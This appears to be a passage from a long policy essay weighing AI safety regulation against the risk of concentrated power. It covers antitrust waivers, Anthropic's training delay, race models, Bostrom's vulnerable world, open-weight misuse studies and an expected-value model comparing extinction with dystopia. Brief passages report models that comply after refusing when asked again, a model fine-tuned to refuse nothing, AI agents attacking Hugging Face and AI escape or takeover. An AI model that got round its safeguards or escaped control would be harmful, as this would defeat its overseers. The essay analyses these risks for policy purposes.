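Antitrust officials from both parties doubted that the companies needed an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their replies. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor Lina Khan thought existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now oversees the division, offered a meeting to any lab with a specific concern.

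Their replies apply more clearly to sharing safety information than to Amodei's second step. Officials said in 2014 that companies could normally share technical details of cyberattacks, which is similar to one lab warning another about a new jailbreak. An agreement on how fast to improve models is much closer to an ordinary cartel, because speed is one of the main ways the labs compete. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, but according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, those talks appeared to be about safety cooperation rather than a broad slowdown.

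The same article describes a narrow exemption proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff. It would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data, but not agree on a pace of development. Reports differ on how broad an exemption the companies themselves want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's proposed waiver as narrow, while *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown.

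A broad antitrust waiver would matter for the concentration of power even if the companies used it responsibly. Under current antitrust law, a smaller competitor could sue the leading labs if they agreed to limits that hurt it. A waiver would remove that option just as the labs gained joint control over the pace of AI. If a regulator set the pace instead, after a public hearing and subject to court review, the smaller company could at least challenge the decision.

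### Who gains from a slowdown

A slowdown could preserve the ranking of developers or let those behind catch up, depending on which developers it restricts and how. If company A is 12 points ahead of company B on a capability measure and both improve by 3 points a month, B is four months behind.

| Arrangement | Effect on B |
|---|---|
| Both slow to 1 point a month | Stays 12 points behind, now equal to 12 months of progress |
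| Both must stop at A's present level | Draws level after 4 months |
| Only A slows to 1 point a month | Draws level after 6 months |
| A stops for six weeks and then resumes its old pace | Ends up 7.5 points, or 2.5 months, behind |

Critics should fear the first arrangement most. A's capability lead is no larger than before, but B needs a year instead of four months to match what A has today. If A wanted to use its lead to gain power over others, it would have three times as long, though its model would also be improving more slowly. The other three arrangements reduce or remove A's lead.

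Amodei's September essay is compatible with more than one of these possibilities. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that he expected the companies to stay in the same order. But the coordination might also involve checkpoints, where a model with some dangerous ability must pass safety tests before its developer can go further. Checkpoints would help followers catch up if they could reuse the leader's safety work, but would widen the gap if the leader kept that work secret or if only the richest companies could afford to pass.

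The same arithmetic applies between countries. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of the major Chinese ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. If the Americans slowed to a third of their pace and the Chinese did not slow, the Chinese would catch up in 9 to 18 months. So the members of an American agreement could entrench themselves against domestic rivals and still lose their lead over foreign ones. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which instead accused Amodei of wanting to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

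### The delays of 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic did part of what Sacks had told it to do by slowing down without a waiver or a new law. It postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building its next frontier model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

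Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help with research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shorter wait fits his claim that competition limits what one company will do alone, but it also fits Sacks' suspicion that he wants others to bear the burden.

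Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), they suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits would let followers catch up, like the second arrangement in the table, as long as the leaders could not secretly exceed the limits.

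Anthropic's delay did not stop anyone else from developing AI. Only Anthropic could decide when to end it, and a competitor that kept working would gain up to six weeks on the company. The gain may be smaller, because Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to offset some of the lost time. The company is also moving more research onto highly restricted computers to protect its methods. This makes theft harder, but also makes it harder for outsiders to learn how the best models work.

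Embedded evaluators could check how Anthropic used the six weeks. But Zvi writes that the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to hide intellectual property. Without that access, outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had spent the time making its next model safer or finding cheaper ways to train it.

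## Whether wider access to advanced AI raises the risk of catastrophe

The critics' fourth premise is that safety measures add more D-risk, weighted by how bad it is, than they remove X-risk. Whether this is true depends partly on how much X-risk the measures remove. A restriction can reduce the number of groups that build frontier models or the number of people who can use them. The risk of losing control depends more on the number of builders, because an AI system could escape from a laboratory before any customer had seen it. The risk of misuse depends more on the number of users, so a rule might greatly reduce one risk but barely affect the other.

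### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical reason to want fewer developers. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions, and otherwise works as intended.

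A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same *s*, and one of them considers cutting it by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop adjusting when the gain equals the loss:

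*s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the risk of disaster = 1 − *µ*/(*en*).

This holds while *µ* is smaller than *en*. Above that, every team chooses complete safety.

If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams create a 50% risk of disaster and five teams create an 80% risk. Halving the enmity, *e*, cuts the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

More teams do not always mean more danger. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for this case give the following risks when *e* = 0.5:

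| Importance of capability | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Low (*µ* = 1) | 56% | 72% |
| High (*µ* = 6) | 2.1% | 0.5% |

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead of the next team runs a 40% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk. A follower can therefore increase the risk by narrowing the gap, even if it doesn't win. This counts against publishing the weights of leading models, if doing so helps followers catch up.

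The model contains no data about real AI companies, and it leaves out misuse and any government that could punish carelessness. A regulator who could make every team keep *s* at 0.9 would hold the risk at 10%, whether there were two teams or fifty. The model therefore supports common safety standards at least as well as it supports shutting teams out. Armstrong and colleagues suggest both mergers between teams and agreements to take more care than competition would allow.

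Fear of dystopia also makes the race more dangerous. A team that expects the winner to rule the world forever has good reason to think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, which means a high *e*. If the teams could credibly promise to share power afterwards, they would have less reason to skip safety precautions.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a reason to restrict who can use a technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

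Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined world, governments could ban research in nuclear physics, but the secret would leak or someone else would discover it. They could confiscate glass and batteries, but not quickly enough to save many cities. Even in his optimistic version, society survives only through strict surveillance and harsh punishments, perhaps including execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials.

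Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless at least one of three conditions changes: states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

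If one person could cause a catastrophe, changing most people's minds would hardly help. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. States would have to catch people while they were still preparing an attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyze the recordings and alert human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

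Bostrom warns that such a system would be "turnkey totalitarianism" even if it were only kept on standby. He does not say that anyone should build it, and he leaves open whether the arguments for it outweigh those against. But critics of AI safety rules can fairly point out that his reasoning starts from a fear of catastrophe and leads to the kind of state these critics worry about.

However, he also suggests narrower measures that could make such a state less necessary. For example, governments could let a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. A closed AI model is similar, because users send requests to a company that can refuse them. If watching a few suppliers were enough to prevent mass murder, governments would have less reason to watch everyone else. Someone who mainly feared dystopia could therefore support early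 restrictions on a few dangerous capabilities. The case for these restrictions is much weaker if the capabilities will soon spread anyway, or if people can defend themselves against them.

### Attackers and defenders

Howard thinks society can defend itself better when everyone has access to powerful AI. Most people want to do good, so wider access should give many more tools to defenders than to attackers. This argument works best when one defender's success protects everyone. If a volunteer finds a flaw in a widely used program before a criminal does, a single correction can protect millions of computers. The argument is weaker for a threat such as a virus, because once one person has released it, even a large number of well-meaning biologists could not recall it.

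Barak makes a similar distinction in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Software is insecure partly because companies earn more from new features than from fixing bugs, and because hospitals and town halls cannot afford staff to install every update and monitor their networks overnight. AI could do this work cheaply. In the longer term, it could help programmers prove mathematically that important software is free of certain kinds of error. Barak accepts that attackers may gain in the short run because they may adopt AI sooner.

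He is less sure about biological weapons. Attackers need materials and equipment as well as information, which helps explain why such attacks are rare. But he thinks many potential attackers could get the materials, so their lack of knowledge protects us more than it does with nuclear weapons. He expects open models to make that knowledge available eventually. He thinks models that refuse dangerous biological questions delay this, and that governments should use the time to screen DNA orders, detect outbreaks earlier and produce vaccines faster.

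Barak wants the best models to be widely available, but part of his argument applies only to closed ones. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to use an American model for an illicit plan. The officer risks little by trying if the model can only refuse, but much more if the company can detect the plan and expose it. To do that, the company has to see the requests, which it can't do when the model runs on somebody else's computers. A company can still give a billion people access to a powerful model without publishing its weights, though they would then depend on that company.

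### What open-weight models add to misuse

The best recent measurements of the gap between open and closed models concern cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute compared the two in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. During most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

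The open models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it usually complied when the testers asked again. The simulated network had no human defenders, so these results may overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

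It is also uncertain how soon open models will match the large improvements that closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 in a later test by the British institute and its American counterpart but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

If open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, keeping a frontier model closed gives defenders about that long to prepare. Large software companies can fix many flaws in that time, especially if they get early access to the closed model. A small hospital that takes a year to install updates gains much less.

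The biological risk from an open model depends on what it adds to the information and models that attackers already have. OpenAI tested this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the test, in which researchers took the role of an attacker with expert knowledge and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They first trained the model until it refused almost no dangerous requests, then trained it to search the web and solve biological problems.

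The altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on an internal test of practical biological knowledge, and lower on the other three internal tests. It made more mistakes than human experts when correcting laboratory instructions. In outside tests it did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models. They did not give the other models the same dangerous training, so they may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

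OpenAI was judging its own product, but its method was stricter than checking whether the released version refused bad requests. The comparison with existing models is a weakness, because if each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can pass the test while total danger keeps growing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's results as evidence that open models have moved much closer to the frontier, and argues that this makes decisions about releasing them more urgent.

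A model can score well on tests without being useful to an amateur. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems to 57 novices. Ten had no scientific training and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers assigned each to one of the two conditions. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets that the experts had attempted, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

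That study took place entirely on computers. A randomised trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found a much smaller effect. It gave 153 novices tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but these differences could have been due to chance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help). The models tested are now more than a year old.

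Neither study shows how much risk open weights add. A direct test would compare novices using an open model without safeguards with novices using a well-guarded closed model. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested closed models, and 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If closed models answer dangerous questions, publishing weights adds less risk. As companies improve the safeguards on closed models, attackers will have more reason to use open ones.

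*Beyond the Binary* reports that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. This is weak evidence of safety, though the paper says it is not evidence at all. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would still be a 73% chance of three years without one. Older models could also do less than present ones, so their record is a poor guide to the risk from the next release.

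The case against open weights is weaker when the danger is loss of control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave this danger out of their list in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* because they know of no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Some of them work for Z.AI, which develops GLM-5.2, so they have an interest in the question. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from a closed laboratory. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model's inner workings, which may help them find ways to control it. The main counterargument is that open models intensify the race, because they help more developers reach the frontier and put pressure on the leader.

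### How regulation could make extinction more likely

Some critics argue that regulation would increase existential risk. In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn makes the case through short stories. In one, Alice works on a company's safety team and suspects that its new model has dangerous capabilities that nobody has found. Her manager orders her to fix the model's poor recognition of people with facial tattoos instead, because the regulator will not approve the model until she does. The model has already passed the standard safety checks, which Congress wrote into law before anyone knew about the danger that worries her.

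The story combines two problems: rules aimed at the wrong danger and false assurance from passing a test. The first problem already exists in China, where the official list of risks begins with political content. But the story doesn't show that Alice would do better without a regulator. Her manager's boss has been impatient for weeks, so without the law the company might have released the model sooner. The story is a better argument for limiting safety laws to catastrophic dangers and letting experts update the tests than for having no regulator. False assurance is harder to prevent, because a company that has passed an official test can always use the result to dismiss an employee's doubts.

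In another story, researchers who want to study how AI models work cannot get a permit for the computing power they need, while defence contractors can. The law was supposed to reduce the risk of extinction, but officials find it easier to deal with large organisations they already know. An exemption for smaller experiments would help most safety researchers, but not those who need to study the largest models.

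1a3orn also imagines that the United States closes its leading AI companies after a frightening film. In this scenario, researchers move to India and Australia, China continues its own work, and within one to four years AI is as advanced as before. The most advanced AI is now developed in countries that care less about safety, and the safety research Americans did on weak systems in the meantime is useless.

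A safety rule could increase the risk of extinction if it pushed AI development abroad. Suppose the first superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of extinction if American companies built it without the rule, 5% if they built it under the rule, and 20% if a careless foreign developer built it. If the rule created a one-in-five chance that a foreign developer would get there first, the overall risk would fall from 10% to 8%. If it created a one-in-two chance, the risk would rise to 12.5%. In this example, the rule increases the overall risk once that chance exceeds one in three.

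Supporters of safety rules can reply that a safety test is much less likely than a ban to drive companies out of the country. Frontier developers also need huge data centres and scarce chips, which they can't easily move. The argument that rules drive companies abroad is strongest against a strict ban in one country and weakest against modest rules that several countries share.

Critics also doubt that governments want to prevent extinction. Most of the victims would be foreigners or people not yet born, who cannot vote in the next election, while a stronger army benefits the government now. A government might therefore restrict civilian AI but build dangerous military systems itself, much as nuclear states kept their weapons while regulating civilian nuclear power. This is a serious objection to rules that exempt the state, but governments can develop military AI whether or not they regulate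 companies.

Supporters of regulation often accept that it may go badly but argue that doing nothing would be worse. The strength of this argument depends on how high the risk would otherwise be. Someone who puts existential risk at 80% without regulation could accept a clumsy law that removed 20 percentage points and added 5 through its mistakes. For someone who puts it at 4%, the same law would do more harm than good, because it could remove at most 4 points and its mistakes would still add 5.

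### Emergency rule after a catastrophe

Most of the attacks people fear from misuse would not kill everyone. Even an engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would not count as X-risk by itself. But it could lead to D-risk, because frightened people may give their rulers powers that the rulers later refuse to give up. Both sides can overlook this when they treat safety rules as a trade-off between X-risk and D-risk.

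Bostrom expects that in the world of easy nuclear weapons, once a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Much smaller shocks have had lasting effects. The Reichstag fire of February 1933 killed nobody, but a decree issued the next day suspended German civil liberties until the Nazi regime fell. After the attacks of September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks. Some of its surveillance powers were due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept renewing them until 2020. Emergency powers do not always last so long. Most democracies lifted their Covid stay-at-home orders within two years.

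Safety rules that prevent a catastrophe can therefore reduce D-risk too. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a huge AI-assisted attack that humanity survives, and a 10% chance that such an attack leads to permanent tyranny. The attack contributes 2 percentage points of D-risk, and a restriction that halves the chance of the attack removes 1 of those points. If the restriction also adds half a point by concentrating power, D-risk still falls by half a point, and the fourth premise fails unless the restriction increases X-risk.

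But a restriction can also make an emergency more dangerous. If a government already controls who may use advanced AI, a leader who wants to abuse a crisis has less power left to seize. In the same example, if the restriction raised the chance that an attack would lead to permanent tyranny from one in ten to one in five, the benefit from preventing attacks would disappear.

The timing of restrictions matters as well. Bostrom suggests that a well-designed surveillance system built in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if it replaced a worse one that a government would otherwise build in a panic. The same could be true of AI rules, because a legislature that meets the week after an attack may leave out court review and expiry dates that it could have included with more time.

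In one of Barak's scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack that is far from catastrophic, and the US government panics and withdraws all new models from general use. Only the AI companies and the national security agencies still have frontier AI. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme of its own. Each country fears the other, until one believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. The emergency restrictions would have concentrated power and brought back the danger of a global catastrophe.

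## How to weigh existential risk against dystopia risk

To judge the fourth premise, a legislator must also weigh the X-risk that a measure removes against the D-risk it adds. Doctors and regulators often face smaller versions of this problem. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a book of case studies on health and the environment, calls the danger that a measure is meant to reduce the *target risk* and any danger that it creates or increases a *countervailing risk*. In the dispute over AI safety rules, X-risk is the target risk and D-risk is the countervailing risk.

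### Target risks and countervailing risks

In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) uses car airbags as an example. By 1997 driver-side airbags had saved about 1,500 lives in the United States and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Weakening the airbags would spare some children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that killed fewer children and saved more adults would be what Graham and Wiener call a risk-superior solution.

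Graham and Wiener distinguish four kinds of trade-off, which Esty summarises in *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), a review of their book. The AI examples here are hypothetical.

| Trade-off | What the measure does | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Increases the risk it was supposed to reduce | An American ban moves frontier research to a less careful country |
| Risk substitution | Creates a different risk | A licensing board prevents an AI takeover but helps a dictator to power |
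| Risk transfer | Moves the same risk to other people | Big companies fix their software with a restricted model, so criminals attack small hospitals instead |
| Risk transformation | Creates a different risk for other people | A country protects itself from AI weapons by controlling computers abroad |

Howard and other critics mainly fear substitution.

Graham and Wiener also explain why regulators neglect countervailing risks. These risks often fall outside an agency's mandate or affect people with no voice in its decisions, and recent, visible disasters get more attention than slow ones. People would probably blame an AI security office for an AI-assisted attack, but they would be much less likely to blame it if power shifted to three companies over twenty years.

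But this analysis is compatible with supporting regulation in general. Wiener thinks three decades of American risk regulation almost certainly did more good than harm. He also insists on counting only the *added* risk. If removing asbestos endangers workers, the countervailing risk is that danger minus the danger of the jobs they would have had otherwise. The critics' third premise requires the same subtraction for AI safety rules.

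Graham and Wiener did not want to leave the weighing of risks to a "physician king", a single agency with the power to settle every trade-off. Esty thought them too cautious and preferred a small group of experts with authority over several agencies. That may be sensible for pesticides, but a central body that decided how much risk of tyranny to accept in exchange for safety from AI would itself concentrate power.

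### A simple model

Comparing extinction with dystopia requires a common scale, whereas airbag regulators could compare lives with lives. One approach is to multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, much as risk analysts multiply the probability of an accident by its severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety introduced the use of "risk" to mean probability multiplied by severity into risk analysis.

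Let *p* be the chance of an X-risk catastrophe, and *q* the chance of a lasting dystopia if humanity avoids that catastrophe. Give extinction a value of 0 and a good future a value of 1, and let *d* be the value of dystopia on the same scale. For simplicity, every X-risk outcome counts as extinction. The chance of a good future is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) and the chance of dystopia is (1 − *p*)*q*, so

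expected value = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*qd* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*(1 − *d*)).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* and *q* both start at 10% and a safety measure cuts *p* to 5%. The measure breaks even if *q* rises just enough to return the expected value to its original level.

| Value of dystopia (*d*) | Expected value without the measure | *q* at break-even | D-risk added at break-even |
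|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 14.7% | 5 percentage points |
| −1 | 0.72 | 12.1% | 2.5 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 0.855 | 20% | 10 percentage points |

The last column uses the overall chance of dystopia, (1 − *p*)*q*, which starts at 9%.

If *d* is 0, dystopia is as bad as extinction and only the chance of a good future matters. The measure prevents an X-risk catastrophe in five of every hundred futures, so it does more harm than good only if it turns more than five of the hundred from good futures into dystopias.

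If *d* is −1, dystopia is as far below extinction as a good future is above it. Turning a good future into a dystopia then loses twice as much as preventing an extinction gains, so the measure does more good than harm only if it creates fewer than half as many dystopias as it prevents extinctions.

If *d* is 0.5, life under the regime is halfway between extinction and a good future. Causing a dystopia then loses half as much value as preventing extinction gains, so *q* can double before the measure stops being worthwhile.

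In the earlier formula for the fourth premise, *w* (how bad dystopia is relative to X-risk outcomes) is therefore 1 − *d*.

The starting level of X-risk matters too. If *p* began at 1% and the measure halved it to 0.5%, *q* could rise only from 10% to about 10.5% when *d* is 0.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, *p* and *q* are separate numbers, but both risks depend on how powerful AI becomes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause either disaster. If it does, the chance of extinction is 20%, and one in five of the futures that avoid extinction becomes a dystopia. If it doesn't, both risks are zero. Suppose a measure then halves the 20% chance of extinction without concentrating anyone's power. Overall X-risk falls from 10% to 5%, but D-risk rises from 8% to 9% because some of the futures saved from extinction become dystopias. It would be unfair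 to blame the measure for concentrating power, but its supporters can't assume that everyone it saves will have a good future.

Counting every X-risk outcome as 0 is also crude. A kind AI guardian might be worth much more than 0, and an AI system that kept people alive in misery would be worth less. The model also leaves out other disasters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) assesses strategies for developing AI against four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and lock-in such as a stable global dictatorship. A measure could reduce both X-risk and D-risk and still be a mistake if it started a war.

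*q* already accounts for the chance of escaping from a dystopia, because it covers only permanent regimes. Suppose a measure raises the chance of a dictatorship from 20% to 30%, and half of all dictatorships would be permanent. Then *q* rises from 10% to 15%, and the measure narrowly fails if *d* is 0. But if the measure also kept courts and opposition parties strong enough that only 40% of dictatorships were permanent, *q* would rise only to 12% and the measure would pass.

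Some measures lower both risks or raise both. If a measure reduced *p* to 5% and *q* to 8%, it would be an improvement whatever the value of *d*, so nobody would have to decide how bad dystopia is. A ban that handed the lead to a careless dictatorship abroad could increase both risks.

The hardest problem is that nobody knows the probabilities. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that gathering evidence about AI risk typically requires building powerful AI, which increases the risk if it is real. Even legislators who agreed on the probabilities might disagree about how to vote. If a measure cut *p* from 10% to 5% and raised *q* from 10% to 13%, a legislator who thought dystopia as bad as extinction should vote for it, and one who set *d* at −1 should vote against it.

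Comparing two risks can also distract people from other options. *Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions* argues that trade-off analysis of plans to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight leaves ethical questions unresolved, understates how different responses affect one another and ignores some alternatives. An analyst who compared an AI licensing board only with having no rules would also be ignoring alternatives.

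### Whether dystopia can be worse than extinction

Ord defines an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilisation with little or no value, which puts *d* close to 0. But the regimes that count as D-risk could be much better or much worse than that.

People who think dystopia can be worse than extinction usually point to suffering. Extinction ends all human suffering along with everything good, whereas a cruel regime could keep causing suffering in every generation. If most lives under it contained more misery than good, each new generation would make the total worse. A regime with very capable AI could also prevent its victims from rebelling, fleeing or killing themselves. If it lasted for millions of years, *d* could be far below −1.

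However, oppression rarely removes everything that makes life worth living. Most people under Stalin and Mao wanted to go on living, and they fell in love, made friends and raised children. A future ruler who needed neither workers nor soldiers would have less reason to terrorise people. In the fictional world run by Apex and its council, most people are comfortable, so *d* might be 0.5 or higher.

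The wish to go on living is imperfect evidence that a life is worth living. People fear death even when their lives are terrible, and many endure a dictatorship because they hope it will end. A permanent regime would eventually destroy that hope. A ruler who didn't need people would also have less reason to feed them.

People also disagree about whether extinction is worse because it prevents future people from being born. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and a trillion more would live in a good future. If the loss of those trillion lives counts against extinction, almost any dystopia in which people were glad to be alive would be better than extinction. But many people think we have no duty to create happy people, though we have a duty not to create miserable ones. On their view, extinction is bad mainly because it kills 8 billion people. A dystopia full of miserable people would be worse,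 since it would add new victims in every generation.

### Whether reversibility should decide

An older version of this dispute concerned nuclear weapons. In 1958 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that worldwide communist rule would be better than a nuclear war that destroyed humanity, partly because tyrannies, unlike extinction, eventually end. Sidney Hook, another philosopher, replied that survival isn't the highest value, and that a willingness to fight was the best way to avoid both war and surrender.

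Russell's argument is strong if tyrannies pass, but advanced AI might make one permanent. A permanent tyranny would be as irreversible as extinction, so we cannot use reversibility to decide which is worse. Reversibility does matter for estimating *q*, because a regime that people could later overthrow does not count as D-risk. Someone who lowers *q* because tyrannies tend to fall, and then raises *d* for the same reason, has counted that reason twice.

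Reversibility still gives some reason to fear extinction more, because humanity could not recover from extinction, while nobody could be certain that a regime would last forever. Suppose a regime that people thought was permanent actually had a 20% chance of giving way to a good future. If *d* were otherwise 0, that chance would raise it to 0.2. The survivors could also judge for themselves whether their lives were worth living. However, the regime's fall could also mean extinction, for example if it lost control of its own AI.

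People might also regain control one day after an AI takeover that leaves them alive. Reversibility is therefore a clearer reason to prefer tyranny to extinction than to prefer rule by people to rule by AI.

### Forecasts of extinction and dystopia

Many people have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, but the questions they answered differ greatly. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper's own survey asked a similar question of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, and the mean answer before the event began was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains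 much of the difference.

On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) showed a 2% chance in November 2025, from 142 forecasters, and a 1% chance on 26 October 2026, from 168. The question doesn't cover later extinctions or any AI takeover that people survive. Forecasters also have little incentive to give a high number, since nobody would be left to reward them for being right.

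In June 2026, Metaculus showed a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred (468 forecasters), and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of humanity (329 forecasters). Both figures assume that a catastrophe occurs, so neither is an estimate of how likely one is.

Forecasts about Aaronson and Barak's five worlds come closest to putting the probabilities of extinction and dystopia on one scale. Metaculus' question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is due to be settled in January 2050. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* is a play-money betting market on the same worlds, which the site's moderators are due to settle in 2150. The first column shows an earlier Metaculus forecast, and the second shows the one from July 2025.

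| World | Metaculus, 195 forecasters | Metaculus, 230 forecasters | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 29.5% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Futurama | 30.8% | 27.1% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 19.2% | 24.7% | 9% |
| Singularia | 12.8% | 20% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | 7.7% | 16.5% | 7% |

The Metaculus forecast for Paperclipalypse more than doubled while only 35 more people joined, although earlier forecasters could also change their predictions. The probability of AI-Dystopia on Manifold is less than half that on Metaculus. The market's creator notes that both dates are too far away to suit anyone betting for profit.

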